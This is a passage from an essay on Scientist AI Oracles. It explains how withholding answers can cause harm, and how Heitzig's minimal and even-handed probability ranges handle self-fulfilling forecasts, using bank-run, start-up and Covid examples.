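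Withholding information can do harm too. In one of the paper's examples, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and without an Oracle the attacker makes a minor attack that leaves her with a payoff of 2. An Oracle trying to help her would announce that she is strong whenever she is, which prevents the attack and gives her 3. But when the Oracle stays silent, the attacker infers that she is weak and launches a major attack, which gives her −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. A guardrail could cause similar harm if people can work out why it has withheld an answer.

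These examples concern people who use an Oracle's knowledge against each other, so they don't rule out a disinterested Oracle. They are part of the misuse that Bengio and colleagues leave out. Access controls could help by letting the Oracle advise only the defender, but a good answer might then let her attack first.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

A disinterested Predictor can predict what would follow each possible announcement, but someone or something still has to choose which one to make. In the bank-run example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would come true if announced. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow written rules that people can check. One acceptable rule is to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no forecast would come true exactly, the scaffold can announce one that comes close.

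A rule based on harm would select 10% for the bank, which seems sensible. The rule is less helpful when the founder asks about her start-up's chances, because people may disagree about which outcome is harmful. If the Oracle gave a set of probabilities, as Heitzig proposes, it would not have to choose a single number.

In that example, if the Oracle announces a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success, the start-up's chance becomes the announced number. If the Oracle announces nothing, the chance is 40%. Requiring the Oracle to report a set that contains the chance resulting from its announcement would still leave it a choice, because 10% alone and 90% alone both meet the requirement. The full range from 0% to 100% also meets it, but would give the founder no information.

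Heitzig's stricter condition takes account of how people use a range. An investor who hears "10% to 40%" might act as if the Oracle had said "10%" or "30% to 40%". The reported set C must consist of exactly the chances that could result from people acting on some part of it:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C }

Here f gives the chance of success after people act on C′. The parts include the empty set, which represents giving no answer, so C always contains the 40% baseline.

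The Oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition. Heitzig uses the Knaster-Tarski theorem to prove that such a set always exists. The proof works because enlarging a set can only add to the reactions that its parts might cause. If the answer doesn't affect the outcome, the smallest set is the ordinary forecast.

To find it, the Oracle starts with the baseline and adds the reactions one by one. By Heitzig's formula, announcing 40% would reduce the start-up's chance to 31%, announcing 31% would reduce it to about 23%, and announcing 23% to 17%. The sequence approaches 10%. If the Oracle may report only a continuous range, it answers 10% to 40%.

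Without that restriction, the smallest set covers roughly 10% to 26%, plus scattered values up to 40%, with gaps between them. The gaps arise because vague answers unsettle the founder in this version, which pulls her chances back towards the baseline. A range is easier to report and calculate, though it includes some values that no reaction would produce.

The smallest answer leaves out 80% and 90%, even though either would come true if the Oracle announced it. Heitzig therefore offers an even-handed version that must include every self-fulfilling forecast as well as the baseline. For the start-up, this gives a range from 10% to 90%, and announcing that range would leave the founder with a chance of about 41%.

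Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast. With the same reaction function as before, announcing 30% lowers it to about 25%, and further corrections lead to 10%. The smallest range is therefore 10% to 30%. The even-handed range is 10% to 90%, because it has to include all three self-fulfilling forecasts.

Both ranges assume, as Heitzig's results on intervals do, that announcing a range causes no stronger reaction than announcing the number in it that would cause the strongest reaction. If "10% to 30%" frightened depositors more than "30%" did, the chance of a run might rise above 30%, and the Oracle would then have to report a wider range.

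### How useful is a range?

A depositor who would withdraw money only if the chance of a run exceeded 50% can use the narrower answer. Under Heitzig's condition, announcing 10% to 30% leads to a chance between 10% and about 25%, so the depositor can leave the money in the bank. The even-handed answer of 10% to 90% is too wide to settle that decision, but it shows the bank and its regulator that public confidence could determine whether the bank survives.

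One end of the range is the chance of a run if the Oracle says nothing, which is roughly what a counterfactual Oracle would report. The other end is the forecast people would reach if they kept asking the Oracle to correct its answer for the answer's own effect. Neither the middle of the range nor its width indicates the Oracle's confidence. A newspaper would need to explain this, since readers might otherwise take "10% to 30%" to mean "probably about 20%".

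Small errors in the baseline can also change the answer completely. As with repeated retraining, the bank's fate turns at 60%:

| Chance of a run if the Oracle says nothing | Smallest range |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5% to 10% |
| 30% | 10% to 30% |
| 59% | 10% to 59% |
| 61% | 61% to 90% |

An Oracle that misjudged the baseline by two percentage points could therefore switch from a fairly reassuring answer to an alarming one. The even-handed range avoids most of this instability but is too wide to guide many decisions.

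A self-consistent set of forecasts can exist even when no single forecast would be correct. In the Covid example, an outbreak happens unless the government expects one and orders social distancing. If the government also orders distancing when it hears "either 0% or 100%", that pair of values is the smallest self-consistent set. The forecast is accurate, but the government learns nothing from it.

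Heitzig's method fits the Scientist AI design fairly well. The Predictor would estimate how people would react to each possible answer, and a separate program would find the smallest set. Developers would train the Predictor only on the accuracy of its estimates, and would have to keep the choice of set from affecting its training. If the program reports whole percentages and rounds the ends of the range outwards, it can finish in a limited number of steps.

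Learning how people react would still be hard. We can observe the consequences of only the published answer, so the Predictor must estimate how readers would have responded to the unpublished ones. A wrong estimate could change the range even if the program followed its rule exactly.

Designers must also choose between the smallest set and the even-handed one, and Heitzig leaves open which is better. He defends leaving out 90% for the founder because repeatedly correcting the forecast, starting from the baseline, wouldn't lead to it. But the founder might want to know that investors would make a confident forecast come true. Under either version, the Oracle can't choose which possibilities to mention, because its designers have made that choice before she asks.
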